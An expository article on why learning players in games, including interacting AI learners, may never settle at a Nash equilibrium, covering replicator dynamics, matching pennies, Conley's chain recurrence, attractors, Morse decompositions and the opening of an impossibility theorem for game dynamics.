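# Chain recurrence as an alternative to Nash equilibrium for predicting interacting AI learners

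## Games, learning rules and the question of where they lead

Chain recurrence is a concept from dynamical systems, the mathematics of things that change over time according to a rule. *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* (Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2018) proposed it as a replacement for the Nash equilibrium, game theory's standard prediction, in settings where several learners keep adjusting to one another. *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) lists examples such as auctions, recommender platforms and large-scale multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many AI systems learn by trial and error while interacting. A Nash equilibrium is a state where the learners could stop adjusting. Whether they do depends on the game and on how they learn, and in some very simple games they never stop.

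### Equilibrium and its defences

A game, in the mathematical sense, consists of players, a finite list of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A *pure profile* is one such combination. Players may also randomise. A *mixed profile* has one probability distribution over actions for each player, and payoffs become expected values. The *strategy space* is the set of all mixed profiles. With two players and two actions each, two numbers specify a mixed profile, namely the probability each player puts on their first action, so the strategy space is a square with the four pure profiles at its corners.

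A *best reply* is a strategy that earns a player as much as possible against what the others are doing. A *Nash equilibrium* is a mixed profile in which everyone is playing a best reply, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) defined the idea and proved that every finite game has at least one such point. In the proof, a profile "counters" a mixed profile P if it gives each player a best reply to P. The profiles that counter P form a convex set, because any blend of two best replies is also a best reply. Also, if each profile in one sequence counters the corresponding profile in another, and both sequences converge, then the limit of the first counters the limit of the second. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees a profile that counters itself, which is an equilibrium. The proof doesn't involve players moving from one profile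 to another, so it gives no reason to think that they would reach an equilibrium.

Nash equilibrium became the default forecast partly because it applies to so many kinds of games. Holt and Roth (2004) recount in *The Nash equilibrium* that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's earlier equilibrium theory mainly covered two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Nash's definition put no restriction on the payoffs or the number of players. By the time he won the Nobel prize, economists were using it to study oligopoly, auctions, voting, arms control and much else, and Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, quote Robert Aumann's judgement that no other solution concept in game theory was used as often in economics.

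There is also an argument for Nash equilibrium: if a forecast of how rational players will behave is not an equilibrium, it attributes a mistake to at least one player, who could do better by departing from it. Myerson (1999), in *Nash Equilibrium and the History of Economic Theory*, explains that this matters to people who study institutions, because a bad result in a model is not evidence that the institution needs reform if a player's error could have caused it. Myerson adds that the argument does not make equilibrium the only sound basis for analysis. The argument also concerns players who understand their environment, and a learner does not yet understand its own.

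Nash's doctoral thesis contains two defences of Nash equilibrium, both discussed at the Nobel seminar. The first concerns ideally rational players who meet once. Eric van Damme pointed out at the seminar that it assumes the players know the game and its solution, and that the solution is unique. Many games have several equilibria. The second defence, which Nash called the "mass-action" interpretation, sounds much more like learning. Large populations play the game repeatedly, and the participants need not know its structure or reason about it; they only gather evidence about which actions do well. But Nash assumed the hard part, which is that each population uses each action with "a stable average frequency". Once the frequencies are stable, equilibrium follows almost at once, since people who know which actions do best against those frequencies will use only those actions.

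Papadimitriou and Piliouras, in *Game Dynamics as the Meaning of a Game*, quote an informal claim often made about Nash equilibrium: "Players will eventually end up there." This claim assumes both that play settles down and that it settles at an equilibrium. The second assumption has good support. At the Nobel seminar, Jörgen Weibull presented a result for a broad class of imitative rules in which, whenever some actions do better than average, at least one of them becomes more common. If a trajectory starts with every action in use and converges, its limit is a Nash equilibrium. The prediction therefore depends on whether play converges. Laboratory experiments with human players do not settle this either. Holt and Roth report that behaviour quickly reaches equilibrium in some games, while in others equilibrium remains a poor predictor however long people play.

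### Rules that reinforce what has paid off

Asking whether play settles requires a *learning dynamic*, a rule that takes the current mixed profile to the next one. In continuous time, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, write it as a continuous function φ(t, x), which gives the players' mixed profile after time t if they start at x. Running the function for t and then for t′ must give the same result as running it for t + t′. In discrete time, the rule is a map that the players apply repeatedly. Milionis and colleagues state that their framework leaves out chance and any memory beyond the current profile.

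The most studied example comes from evolutionary biology. Write p(a) for the probability a player puts on action a, v(a) for the payoff that action would earn against the others' current mixes, and v̄ for the player's current average payoff. The *replicator dynamic* is

dp(a)/dt = p(a) · [v(a) − v̄].

An action that beats the player's average grows and an action that falls short shrinks, each in proportion to how common it already is. In the biological reading p(a) is the share of a type in a population and v(a) its number of offspring. An action with probability zero stays at zero, however well it would have done, so every pure profile is a stationary point whether or not it is an equilibrium. (This is why Weibull's result needs every action in use at the start.)

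*Multiplicative weights* is the discrete counterpart. After each round the player multiplies the probability of every action by a factor that rises with its payoff, and rescales so that the total is one:

new p(a) = p(a) · exp(η·v(a)) / Σ_b p(b) · exp(η·v(b)).

The learning rate is η. Suppose a player chooses between two actions with equal probability, one earning +1 and the other −1. With η = 0.1, one round of multiplicative weights raises the probability of the better action to 0.55. The replicator dynamic gives the same result to two decimals over a time of 0.1 because it is the limit of multiplicative weights as the steps become small, as Papadimitriou and Piliouras explain in their 2018 paper.

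Both belong to a larger family, *follow-the-regularized-leader* (FTRL). Here the player keeps a running total Y(a) of what each action would have earned so far, and plays

p = the mix q that maximises Σ_a Y(a)·q(a) − h(q).

Without the penalty h, the player would jump to whichever action had the highest total and jump again when another overtook it. Because h is larger for lopsided mixes, it makes these shifts gradual. If h is the negative entropy Σ q(a)·log q(a), the solution is the softmax, with p(a) proportional to exp(Y(a)). The log of the ratio of two actions' probabilities then equals the difference between their totals, and differentiating this with respect to time gives the replicator dynamic. A squared penalty gives a different member of the family, in which an action's probability can drop to exactly zero and rise again later if its total recovers.

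All three rules shift probability towards actions that have worked, without any player reasoning about anyone else. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, stress that such players need not know the rules of the game, or even that they are in one. But the formulas require each player to learn what every one of its actions would have earned against the others' current mixes, including the actions it did not take. A system that sees only the reward for the action it took has to estimate the rest.

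### Matching pennies

Two players each show a coin. One of them, the matcher, wins a point from the other if both coins show the same side and loses a point if they don't.

| | Opponent shows heads | Opponent shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Matcher shows heads** | matcher +1, opponent −1 | matcher −1, opponent +1 |
| **Matcher shows tails** | matcher −1, opponent +1 | matcher +1, opponent −1 |

Let x be the matcher's probability of playing heads and y the opponent's. The only Nash equilibrium is x = y = 1/2. If either player favored one side of the coin, the other would have a single best reply, and against that reply the first player would do better to favor the other side.

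Now let both players learn by the replicator dynamic. Heads earns the matcher y − (1 − y) = 2y − 1, tails earns the opposite, and the average comes to (2x − 1)(2y − 1). Putting these into the formula, and doing the same for the opponent with the signs reversed, gives

dx/dt = 2x(1 − x)(2y − 1),

dy/dt = −2y(1 − y)(2x − 1).

While the opponent favours heads, the matcher drifts towards heads. Once the matcher favours heads, the opponent drifts towards tails. When the opponent plays tails more than half the time, the matcher drifts back towards tails, and so on. Play therefore goes round the equilibrium, but it could spiral inwards, spiral outwards or do neither.

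It does neither, because the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) never changes. The logarithm of x(1 − x) changes at the rate (1 − 2x)/(x(1 − x)) times dx/dt, which simplifies to −2(2x − 1)(2y − 1). The same calculation for y(1 − y) gives +2(2x − 1)(2y − 1). The two rates cancel, so the logarithm of the product is constant.

The product reaches its maximum, 1/16, only at the equilibrium, which is the centre of the square. The points where it has any given smaller positive value form a closed loop around the equilibrium. No point on the loop is stationary, so play circles it forever and never converges to the equilibrium. For example, a pair that starts at x = 0.9, y = 0.5, where the product is 0.0225, passes through (0.5, 0.1), (0.1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9) before returning to its starting point.

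The learners' time-averaged play converges, even though their current play keeps cycling. The logarithm of x/(1 − x) changes at the rate 2(2y − 1). Over a full loop x returns to its starting value, so the total change is zero and y must average exactly 1/2. By the same reasoning, x also averages 1/2. The matcher's expected payoff at any moment is (2x − 1)(2y − 1), which swings between −0.4 and +0.4 on the loop above. This payoff equals −1/2 times the rate of change of the logarithm of x(1 − x), so over a full loop it averages zero, which is what the matcher would earn at equilibrium.

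The equilibrium therefore predicts the players' total winnings over a long period well enough, but it can be badly wrong about how they play at a given moment. When x = 0.9, for example, the chance of heads is 90%, but the equilibrium forecast is 50%.

Much of the reassurance that people take from convergence theorems in zero-sum games concerns average play. Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018) ask whether it would be meaningful to say that the moon "converges weakly" to the earth when one could say that it orbits it. *No-regret learning in harmonic games* (2024) likewise notes that time-averaging can conceal anything from cycles to chaos. Milionis and colleagues cite cases of both cycles and chaos in which the guarantee about averages still holds, so convergence of the average is very weak evidence that play has settled.

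Similar loops occur in other games and under other learning rules. Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that in any two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every action, almost every trajectory of continuous-time FTRL comes back arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often, even if the two players use different penalties. The proof tracks the differences among each player's running totals instead of the probabilities. Because an action's payoff depends on the other player's mix and not on one's own, the motion preserves volume in the space of these differences, so a cloud of starting points may stretch and fold but cannot shrink to a point. A conserved quantity, of which the product above is a special case, stops the cloud from running off to infinity. Given these two properties, a theorem that Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 for the three-body problem implies that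 almost every trajectory keeps returning near its start.

If a zero-sum game has no equilibrium that uses every action, some actions die out and play keeps wandering among the rest. Play is certain to settle only when the game has just one equilibrium and that equilibrium is pure, which the same paper calls a fairly restrictive requirement. The result depends on continuous time. Papadimitriou and Piliouras note that with finite steps, play in these games drifts outwards towards the boundary, so it still doesn't settle at the equilibrium.

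### The outcomes of the dynamic as the meaning of the game

When learning dynamics miss the equilibrium, Papadimitriou and Piliouras argue, researchers should base the forecast on the dynamics rather than treat those dynamics as a curiosity. They presented this idea at a theoretical computer science conference in 2016, extended it in the 2018 paper, and gave it its best-known wording in *Game Dynamics as the Meaning of a Game*, an essay dated June 2018. They argue that if games are thought experiments, researchers should study how the experiments come out. They name several forerunners, including Peyton Young, who proposed in 1993 that the outcome of a game is the long-run distribution of a noisy learning process.

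The essay compares matching pennies with a coordination game in which both players lose a point if they choose the same action and lose nothing otherwise. Under the replicator dynamic, each game has five stationary points, the four corners of the square and the centre. In the coordination game, almost every trajectory ends at one of the two corners where the actions differ. Players reach the centre only if both start with exactly the same probabilities, and any small disturbance then drives them away from it. The centre is nevertheless a Nash equilibrium in both games, although play around it is very different. Papadimitriou and Piliouras propose instead that a point is an outcome if play keeps returning to it, even after a small disturbance. By this definition, the coordination game has two outcomes, and every point of the square is an outcome in matching pennies.

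That definition works because the square is two-dimensional, so trajectories cannot cross, and they end in a stationary point, a cycle, or at worst a loop that joins stationary points. With more players or more actions, play can be chaotic and may never repeat. Papadimitriou and Piliouras therefore turned to chain recurrence, which the mathematician Charles Conley had developed by the late 1970s. Roughly, a point is chain recurrent if play could return to it with arbitrarily small jumps along the way. The essay then replaces the sets of such points with a finite object that one can compute from the players' profitable deviations, and proposes this object as the "outcome, or meaning, of the game".

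The proposal has drawbacks. A Nash equilibrium depends on the game alone, whereas the new forecast also needs a learning dynamic, so somebody who does not know how the players learn may not be able to make it. Papadimitriou and Piliouras also worry that if a player's learning rule makes its behaviour predictable, others have a reason to abandon their own rules and exploit it. They reply that such a deviation is simply a new dynamic, which a good theory would also cover, but in 2018 they hoped for this and had not proved it. For matching pennies, the forecast is "every point of the square", which is true but not very helpful. Papadimitriou and Piliouras interpret this as a finding that play is unpredictable when players' interests clash and much easier to predict when they agree. Still, an observer who knew the starting point and the conserved product could make a much more precise forecast.

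In more recent work, Abbadi and colleagues report that under FTRL, the points that attract nearby play and keep it there are exactly the *strict* equilibria, pure profiles from which every player would lose by deviating alone. Mixed equilibria are therefore never stable in this sense. A game like matching pennies has no strict equilibrium, so no single point can be the right forecast of its current play. Abbadi and colleagues ask instead which regions of the strategy space can be stable outcomes. This leaves open which object to predict for learners that adapt to each other. That object would have to exist in every game, be where the learners end up, and be small enough to be informative.

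## Chain recurrence, attractors and Conley's theorem

Learners that never settle may still keep returning to some parts of the strategy space and leave others for good, so forecasting their play requires a definition of "returning". Mathematicians have several, each looser than the last. In *The Fundamental Theorem of Dynamical Systems*, Lewis (2025) explains Conley's work as showing that no definition looser than chain recurrence is needed.

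### From fixed points to chain recurrent points

A *fixed point* of a learning dynamic is a mixed profile that never changes. In matching pennies under the replicator dynamic, the centre of the square is a fixed point. Most of the square consists of loops, on which the players keep returning to their starting mixes but never stay there. A *periodic point* is a profile that returns exactly to itself after some finite time, so the centre and every point on the loops are periodic.

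Requiring exact return would still be too strict. Papadimitriou and Piliouras give the example of two points moving round two circles of equal length, one of them √2 times as fast as the other. Because √2 is irrational, the two points never complete a whole number of laps at the same time, so the pair never returns exactly to its starting position. But it gets very close. After 5 laps of the slower point, the faster one has done 7.07; after 12, it has done 16.97; and after 29, it has done 41.01. A *recurrent point* is one whose trajectory comes arbitrarily close to it infinitely often, which means that the point belongs to its own limit set.

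Conley wanted an even looser kind of recurrence, one suited to systems whose equations are only roughly known. Norton (1995), in *The fundamental theorem of dynamical systems*, quotes the preface to Conley's 1978 monograph, which contrasts the planets with animal populations. Differential equations describe the motion of planets very accurately, but for populations, people have only a rough relation between the quantities they can see and the rates at which those quantities change. A kind of recurrence that disappears when the equations are slightly wrong isn't much use for problems like populations, so Conley built small errors into the definition.

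Write φ(t, x) for the place where play will be after time t if it starts at x. An *(ε, T)-chain* from x to y is a sequence of points x = x₀, x₁, …, xₙ = y together with times t₀, …, tₙ₋₁, each at least T, such that

distance between φ(tᵢ, xᵢ) and xᵢ₊₁ is less than ε, for every i from 0 to n − 1.

An (ε, T)-chain ending at y follows the dynamic for a time of at least T, jumps by less than ε, and repeats these steps until it reaches y. A point is *chain recurrent* if, for every ε > 0 and every T > 0, some (ε, T)-chain leads from the point back to itself. Finding such a chain for one value of ε is therefore not enough to show that a point is chain recurrent.

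Papadimitriou and Piliouras explain chain recurrence with a story about rounding. Alice simulates the dynamic on a computer that makes an error of up to ε at each step, and a demon, Bob, chooses the errors. Alice's starting point is chain recurrent if Bob can always fool her into believing it is periodic, however precise her computer is.

Without the minimum time T, Bob could make a jump at every instant and move Alice anywhere he liked, regardless of the dynamic. This problem does not arise in discrete time, because each jump follows a full step of the learning rule.

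### A circle on which every trajectory converges

Chain recurrence differs most sharply from the stricter definitions in cases like the following one. Let a point move round a circle, with its angle θ changing at the rate

dθ/dt = 1 − cos θ.

The speed is zero at θ = 0 and positive everywhere else, so a point that starts elsewhere moves anticlockwise and approaches θ = 0 from the clockwise side. As it moves, cot(θ/2) falls at a constant rate of 1. A point that starts at θ = π/2, where the cotangent is 1, has reached about θ = −0.04 by time 51, where the cotangent is −50. It keeps getting closer to 0 but never reaches it. Every trajectory on the circle has this limit, and θ = 0 is the only recurrent point.

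Now let Bob interfere, with ε = 0.1. At time 51 he moves the point from −0.04 to 0.04, a jump of 0.08. The dynamic then carries it away from 0, and 49 time units later it is back at π/2. If ε is smaller, Bob has to wait longer before he jumps. If T is larger, he can put the point exactly on θ = 0, leave it there for at least T, and then nudge it forward to a place from which the trip back to the start also takes at least T. He can do this for any ε, any T and any starting point, so the whole circle is chain recurrent.

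A limit set is where an exact trajectory ends up, whereas the chain recurrent set is where play can return with the help of arbitrarily small disturbances. On this circle, a forecast of "θ = 0" would be right for every undisturbed trajectory, but one tiny push forwards from there would send play on a complete lap. Lipiński, Mischaikow and Mrozek (2023) recall in *Morse Predecomposition of an Invariant Set* that limit sets on a compact space (here, a closed and bounded one, like the strategy space) always consist of chain recurrent points. So the chain recurrent set includes every place where a trajectory ends up, but it can also include places where none does.

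Knowing that every trajectory converges to a fixed point therefore doesn't tell you which points are chain recurrent. Norton compares two rules that move a point round a circle in discrete steps. Both have the same two fixed points, at the top and bottom, and under both every trajectory converges to one of them. Under the first rule, all other points move anticlockwise, so Bob can push play past each fixed point in turn, and the whole circle is chain recurrent. Under the second, points on both sides climb towards the top. Bob can dislodge play from the bottom and let it rise, but he can't get it back down with small jumps, so only the two fixed points are chain recurrent.

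Two chain recurrent points belong to the same *chain component* if, for every ε and T, chains lead from each to the other. In a compact space, according to theorems that Papadimitriou and Piliouras collect, each component is closed, connected and invariant, meaning that a trajectory inside it stays inside, and the components are exactly the connected pieces of the chain recurrent set. The components are partially ordered, with one below another if chains lead to it from the other. Two different components cannot each reach the other, because they would then be a single component. Norton's climbing rule has two components, and the top of the circle is the *lower* one, since play can go there from the bottom but cannot come back.

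### Attractors and trapping regions

Checking every ε and T by hand would be hopeless for most games. Attractors give another way to find the chain recurrent points.

A *trapping region* is a region that the dynamic carries strictly into its own interior. Precisely, there is a time T after which every point that started in the region lies inside it and away from its edge, and stays so from then on. If you follow the whole region forwards forever, what remains is an *attractor*, a closed invariant set that uniformly draws in everything starting near it. The attractor's *basin* is the set of all starting points whose trajectories end in it. The points outside the basin form its *dual repeller*. (Lewis calls these sets "attracting sets", because many authors keep the word "attractor" for sets that contain no smaller one.)

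Lewis illustrates them with the equation dx/dt = x(1 − x) on the interval from 0 to 1. This is also the replicator dynamic for a player whose first action always earns one point more than the second, where x is the probability of the first action. The interval from 1/2 to 1 is a trapping region. Its attractor is the point 1, whose basin is everything except 0, the dual repeller. After one unit of time, a player who started at x = 1/2 has reached 0.731, and any player who started higher is above that. So if Bob must wait at least one time unit between jumps, and each jump is smaller than 0.23, he can never get play out of the region.

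Every trapping region in a compact space has a margin like this, though it may be much thinner. Suppose a point is in transit, meaning that it lies in the basin of some attractor but not in the attractor itself. Then there is a trapping region that excludes the point but that its trajectory later enters. Because of the region's margin, sufficiently small jumps can't take play back out, so the point is not chain recurrent.

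The converse is also true. If a point x is not chain recurrent, then for some ε and T no chain leads from x back to x. The points that chains with this ε and T do reach from x form a trapping region, because following the dynamic from any of them for time T and then jumping by less than ε leads only to points that chains also reach. x lies outside this region, but its trajectory enters the region and moves towards the attractor inside.

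A point is chain recurrent exactly when, for every attractor, it lies in either that attractor or its dual repeller. This criterion combines the two halves, and *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph* (Biggar and Shames, 2022) uses it throughout. On the circle with dθ/dt = 1 − cos θ, the motion carries play out of the leading end of any arc, so no arc is a trapping region. The only attractor is therefore the whole circle, and every point on it is chain recurrent.

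### The fundamental theorem

Conley's theorem of 1978 concerns any continuous-time flow on a compact space. It guarantees a continuous function V on the space, now called a complete Lyapunov function, with these properties:

- V strictly decreases along every trajectory outside the chain recurrent set.
- V is constant on each chain component and takes different values on different components.
- The values that V takes on the chain recurrent set do not fill any interval.

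So play runs downhill for as long as it is outside the chain recurrent set, and each trajectory's limit set lies in a single component. Papadimitriou and Piliouras describe this by saying that every game becomes a "potential" game once chain recurrent sets replace equilibria as the solution. (In a potential game, discussed below, a single quantity always rises until play reaches a rest point.)

Norton sketches how to build V. A dynamic on a compact space has at most countably many attractors, so one can number them. For the nth attractor, take a continuous function gₙ that equals 0 on the attractor and 1 on its dual repeller, and that strictly decreases along every trajectory in between. Then set

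V = Σₙ 2gₙ / 3ⁿ.

A point that is not chain recurrent is still moving towards at least one attractor, so at least one term decreases there and none increases. At a chain recurrent point every gₙ is 0 or 1, so the base-3 digits of V are all 0 or 2, and they show which attractors contain the point. Two chain recurrent points have the same value of V only if they belong to the same attractors, and points that do are in the same component. The numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 2 form the Cantor set, which contains no interval.

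Norton proposed the name "fundamental theorem of dynamical systems" for this result, comparing it to the factoring of whole numbers into primes. Researchers extended it from continuous time to repeated maps during the 1980s and 1990s, so it also covers step-by-step rules such as multiplicative weights. The theorem needs some care outside compact spaces. Lewis gives the example of a steady sideways drift on a half-plane, where either every point or no point is chain recurrent under Conley's original definition, depending on how one measures distance. This isn't a problem for mixed profiles, because the strategy space is compact, but it could be for the running totals in follow-the-regularized-leader, which are unbounded.

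The theorem guarantees a forecaster only that V exists. To write V down, you would already need to know all the attractors, and V doesn't show how long play takes to reach lower values of V or what play does within a component. Lewis warns that motion within the chain recurrent set can be extremely complicated. In matching pennies, V is constant.

### Why the forecast is the lowest components

The chain recurrent set contains too much to be a good forecast, even though Conley's theorem makes it look like a natural one. It includes every fixed point, even those that repel all nearby play. In Norton's climbing rule, the bottom and the top of the circle are both chain recurrent, but nobody would predict that play stays at the bottom.

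*α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019), a paper on ranking AI agents by how they perform against one another, therefore considers only the lowest components in the partial order, which it calls sink chain components. Arbitrarily small disturbances can carry play from any other component down to a different one, but chains from a lowest component lead nowhere else. If there are finitely many components, each lowest one is an attractor.

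When there are infinitely many components, a lowest component may not be an attractor. In a compact space there is always a lowest component, although Biggar and Shames give the infinite order as a reason why there might be none. As you descend through the components, the sets of points you can still reach are closed and nested, so they have a point in common, and a component reachable from that point is lower than all those you passed.

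Consider a dynamic on the interval from 0 to 1 that has fixed points at 0 and at 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and moves every other point downwards. (One such rule is dx/dt = −x³ sin²(π/x).) Each fixed point is its own component, and 0 is the lowest. Play that starts at 0.4 converges to 1/3. If a disturbance pushes it below 1/3, it converges to 1/4, and it needs another disturbance to leave. There are other fixed points arbitrarily close to 0, so 0 is not an attractor, and an undisturbed trajectory ends there only if it starts there. Even when there are few components, an undisturbed trajectory can converge to one that isn't lowest. Predicting that play will end in a lowest component assumes that disturbances will eventually dislodge it from the others, and the definition doesn't specify how long that might take.

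Biggar and Shames proved that, under the replicator dynamic, chains lead from every chain recurrent point down to a lowest component, and that each lowest component contains at least one pure profile. A game has finitely many pure profiles, so it has finitely many lowest components. Omidshafiei and colleagues had already shown that there are finitely many lowest components that attract nearby play, but not that any exist.

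Biggar and Shames's proof relies on the fact that the replicator dynamic preserves volume after a change of variables, the same property that keeps play cycling in zero-sum games. The dynamic therefore can't shrink a neighbourhood onto an attractor in the interior of the strategy space, so every attractor must touch the boundary. The boundary consists of smaller games in which some actions have probability zero, and the same argument applies to each of them in turn, until only pure profiles are left. Biggar and Shames then show that, for any chain recurrent point, some pure profile lies in every attractor that contains the point, and that chains lead from the point to that profile.

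### A coordination game

Return to the coordination game in which both players lose a point if they choose the same action. With x and y as the players' probabilities of choosing their first action, the replicator dynamic is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2y),

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − 2x).

Omidshafiei and colleagues list five chain components for a coordination game like this, namely the four corners of the square and its centre. The corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), where the players choose the same action, repel all nearby play. The centre draws play in along the diagonal x = y and pushes it away in every other direction. The corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the actions differ, are attractors. In the partial order, the repelling corners are at the top, the centre is in the middle, and the attracting corners are at the bottom. So the forecast is the two attracting corners, where the players coordinate successfully.

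Play that starts with x greater than y ends at (1, 0), and play that starts with x less than y ends at (0, 1). One can verify part of this without solving any equations. In the smaller square where x is at least 0.6 and y is at most 0.4, x increases along the edge x = 0.6 and y decreases along the edge y = 0.4. Play can't leave this square, so it is a trapping region for (1, 0).

The dual repeller of (1, 0) is the triangle where x is at most y, which includes the other attractor, (0, 1). The word "repeller" is a bit misleading here, since it only means that play starting in this set never converges to (1, 0).

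### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, undisturbed play stays on one loop forever, because the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) never changes. Suppose Bob can shift play slightly between laps and wants to move it from (0.9, 0.5) to the centre with ε = 0.01. He lets play go round for as many laps as T requires, shifts it inwards by just under 0.01, and repeats. Forty-one shifts are enough. He can move play outwards in the same way, so chains connect every point of the square to every other. The square is therefore a single component, and the only attractor is the square itself.

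Papadimitriou and Piliouras proved the same result for every two-player zero-sum game that has a Nash equilibrium in which both players use all their actions. Under the replicator dynamic, the entire strategy space of such a game is one chain component. The proof starts from a quantity that stays constant as play evolves, the sum of the two players' Kullback–Leibler divergences from the equilibrium mix to the current mix. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In matching pennies the sum equals −½ log(16·x(1 − x)y(1 − y)), so it and the product above determine each other.

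As in the earlier argument for cycling, conservation and preservation of volume imply that almost every starting point is recurrent, and therefore chain recurrent. The chain recurrent set is closed, so it must include every point in the strategy space. Components are the connected pieces of the chain recurrent set, and the strategy space is connected, so there is only one component.

The theorem also holds if one player's payoffs are a fixed multiple of the other's losses, and for networks in which each pair of neighbours plays a zero-sum game, provided in both cases that some equilibrium uses every action. The theorem does not apply without such an equilibrium. Suppose one player in a zero-sum game has two actions, and the first always gives a lower payoff than the second. Whenever that player mixes the two, the probability of the worse action keeps falling and small enough jumps can't restore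 it, so none of these mixed points is chain recurrent.

### Potential games

A *potential game* is one with a function Φ on the pure profiles such that, whenever one player changes action, that player's payoff changes by the same amount as Φ. In a *weighted* potential game, the two changes are proportional, with a positive constant for each player. The coordination game is a potential game, with the players' shared payoff as Φ. Under the replicator dynamic, the expected value of Φ rises whenever the players' mixed strategies are changing.

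Points that aren't fixed can be chain recurrent even when some quantity decreases whenever anything moves. Papadimitriou and Piliouras illustrate this with a counterexample of Conley's, in which every point on the boundary of a square is fixed and every other point moves straight down. Height decreases along every moving path, yet the whole square is chain recurrent. A chain can follow the motion almost to the bottom, jump onto the edge, travel around the boundary to the top in small jumps, and then jump back into the interior. It can climb this way because there are fixed points at every height.

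In a weighted potential game, the potential Φ is a polynomial on each face of the strategy space, and its slope at a fixed point is zero in every direction along the face. By Sard's theorem, the values a smooth function takes at such points form a set of measure zero, so between any two different values of Φ there is a level with no fixed point on it. The region above that level is a trapping region, and small enough jumps can't bring play back below it. Papadimitriou and Piliouras conclude that under the replicator dynamic the chain recurrent set of a weighted potential game is exactly its set of fixed points, and that the chain components are the connected pieces of that set.

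Their theorem uses the word "equilibria" for these fixed points, which can be confusing because many of them are not Nash equilibria. Suppose two firms each decide whether to adopt a new standard, and each earns 1 if both adopt and nothing otherwise. If x and y are the probabilities of adopting, then

dx/dt = x(1 − x)y,

dy/dt = y(1 − y)x.

Every point on the edges x = 0 and y = 0 is fixed, and these edges meet at (0, 0) to form one L-shaped component. The only other component is the corner (1, 1), where both firms adopt. Most points on the L are not Nash equilibria. If x is positive and y is zero, for example, the second firm would gain by adopting, but the replicator dynamic never raises an action's probability from zero. The corner (0, 0) is a Nash equilibrium because neither firm gains by adopting alone. However, a small jump off the L lets play move to (1, 1), which is the single lowest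 component and a better forecast than the list of Nash equilibria.

Biggar and Shames show that the lowest components of a potential game are exactly its pure Nash equilibria, provided that no player is ever indifferent between two of their actions when the others' actions are fixed. In such games, using the lowest components as the forecast keeps the pure Nash equilibria and drops the mixed ones.

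### Small changes in the dynamic

The exact chain recurrent set is also "brittle", as Milionis and colleagues put it, because a slight change in the dynamic can alter it completely. They therefore recommend a coarser description. In the circle example, if the equation becomes dθ/dt = 1.001 − cos θ, there is no fixed point left. Play goes round forever, taking about 140 time units per lap, and the whole circle is still chain recurrent. If the equation instead becomes dθ/dt = 0.999 − cos θ, two fixed points appear, an attracting one at about −0.045 and a repelling one at about 0.045, and these two points are the entire chain recurrent set. Any reduction of the constant from 1, however small, has this effect.

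The result for matching pennies is just as sensitive to small changes. Suppose that both players learn by the replicator dynamic but also drift slowly towards an even mix, so that dx/dt gains a term μ(½ − x) and dy/dt gains μ(½ − y). The product that was constant without the drift now rises everywhere except at the centre, and all play spirals in to the Nash equilibrium. The chain recurrent set is the entire square when μ = 0, but a single point for any positive μ, even one in a million. The zero-sum theorem's conclusion therefore depends on the learners following the replicator dynamic exactly, and Milionis and colleagues point out that learning rules only roughly approximate how players behave.

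They propose using *Morse decompositions* instead. As Lipiński and colleagues define it, a Morse decomposition is a finite collection of separate invariant sets with a partial order, such that every trajectory outside them comes from one set and goes to a strictly lower one. A Morse graph is a diagram of the decomposition, with arrows for the possible descents. Each set must also be *isolated*, which means that it lies in the interior of a closed neighbourhood containing no other complete trajectory. The five components of the coordination game form a Morse decomposition. In any game, the entire strategy space taken as one set is also a Morse decomposition, but it provides no information.

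The advantage is that isolating neighbourhoods survive small changes to the dynamic. Lipiński and colleagues cite a theorem that a neighbourhood that isolates an invariant set for one dynamic also does so for every sufficiently similar dynamic in a continuous family. With dθ/dt = 0.999 − cos θ, the two fixed points form a Morse decomposition, and short arcs around them remain isolating neighbourhoods if the 0.999 changes slightly. With dθ/dt = 1 − cos θ, the point θ = 0 can't be a Morse set on its own, because trajectories leave it and come back, and a set can't be lower than itself. The only Morse decomposition therefore consists of the whole circle, and it stays valid whichever way the equation changes. In matching pennies, the only Morse decomposition is likewise the whole square, which remains a correct but very rough description after one adds the drift.

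This robustness comes with some loss of detail. A game can have several Morse decompositions, so the analyst has to choose how fine a decomposition to use. Milionis and colleagues note that the finest one, if one exists, consists of the chain components, and decompositions closer to it may leave less margin for error. A Morse decomposition also doesn't describe what happens within each set. Lipiński and colleagues give an example in which one set contains three fixed points and the trajectories that connect them, and no Morse decomposition can separate the three points. Other tools, such as the Conley index, can recover part of the missing information. The index can be used to prove that a region contains an invariant set without locating it exactly.

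## Games in which no deterministic learning rule always reaches equilibrium

Players who learn by the replicator dynamic circle the equilibrium of matching pennies forever. Game theorists have proposed dozens of other learning rules, often hoping to find one that reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that no deterministic rule does this, under a strict definition of "reaches". Their proof needs only one game, with two players and three actions each. The result holds however much the players know or can compute, because the obstacle is the shape of the game's set of equilibria.

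### Three ways a dynamic can match a game's equilibria

In their 2022 preprint, Milionis and colleagues set out three conditions that a learning dynamic might satisfy in a given game:

- Every Nash equilibrium is a fixed point.
- The fixed points are exactly the Nash equilibria.
- The chain recurrent points are exactly the Nash equilibria.

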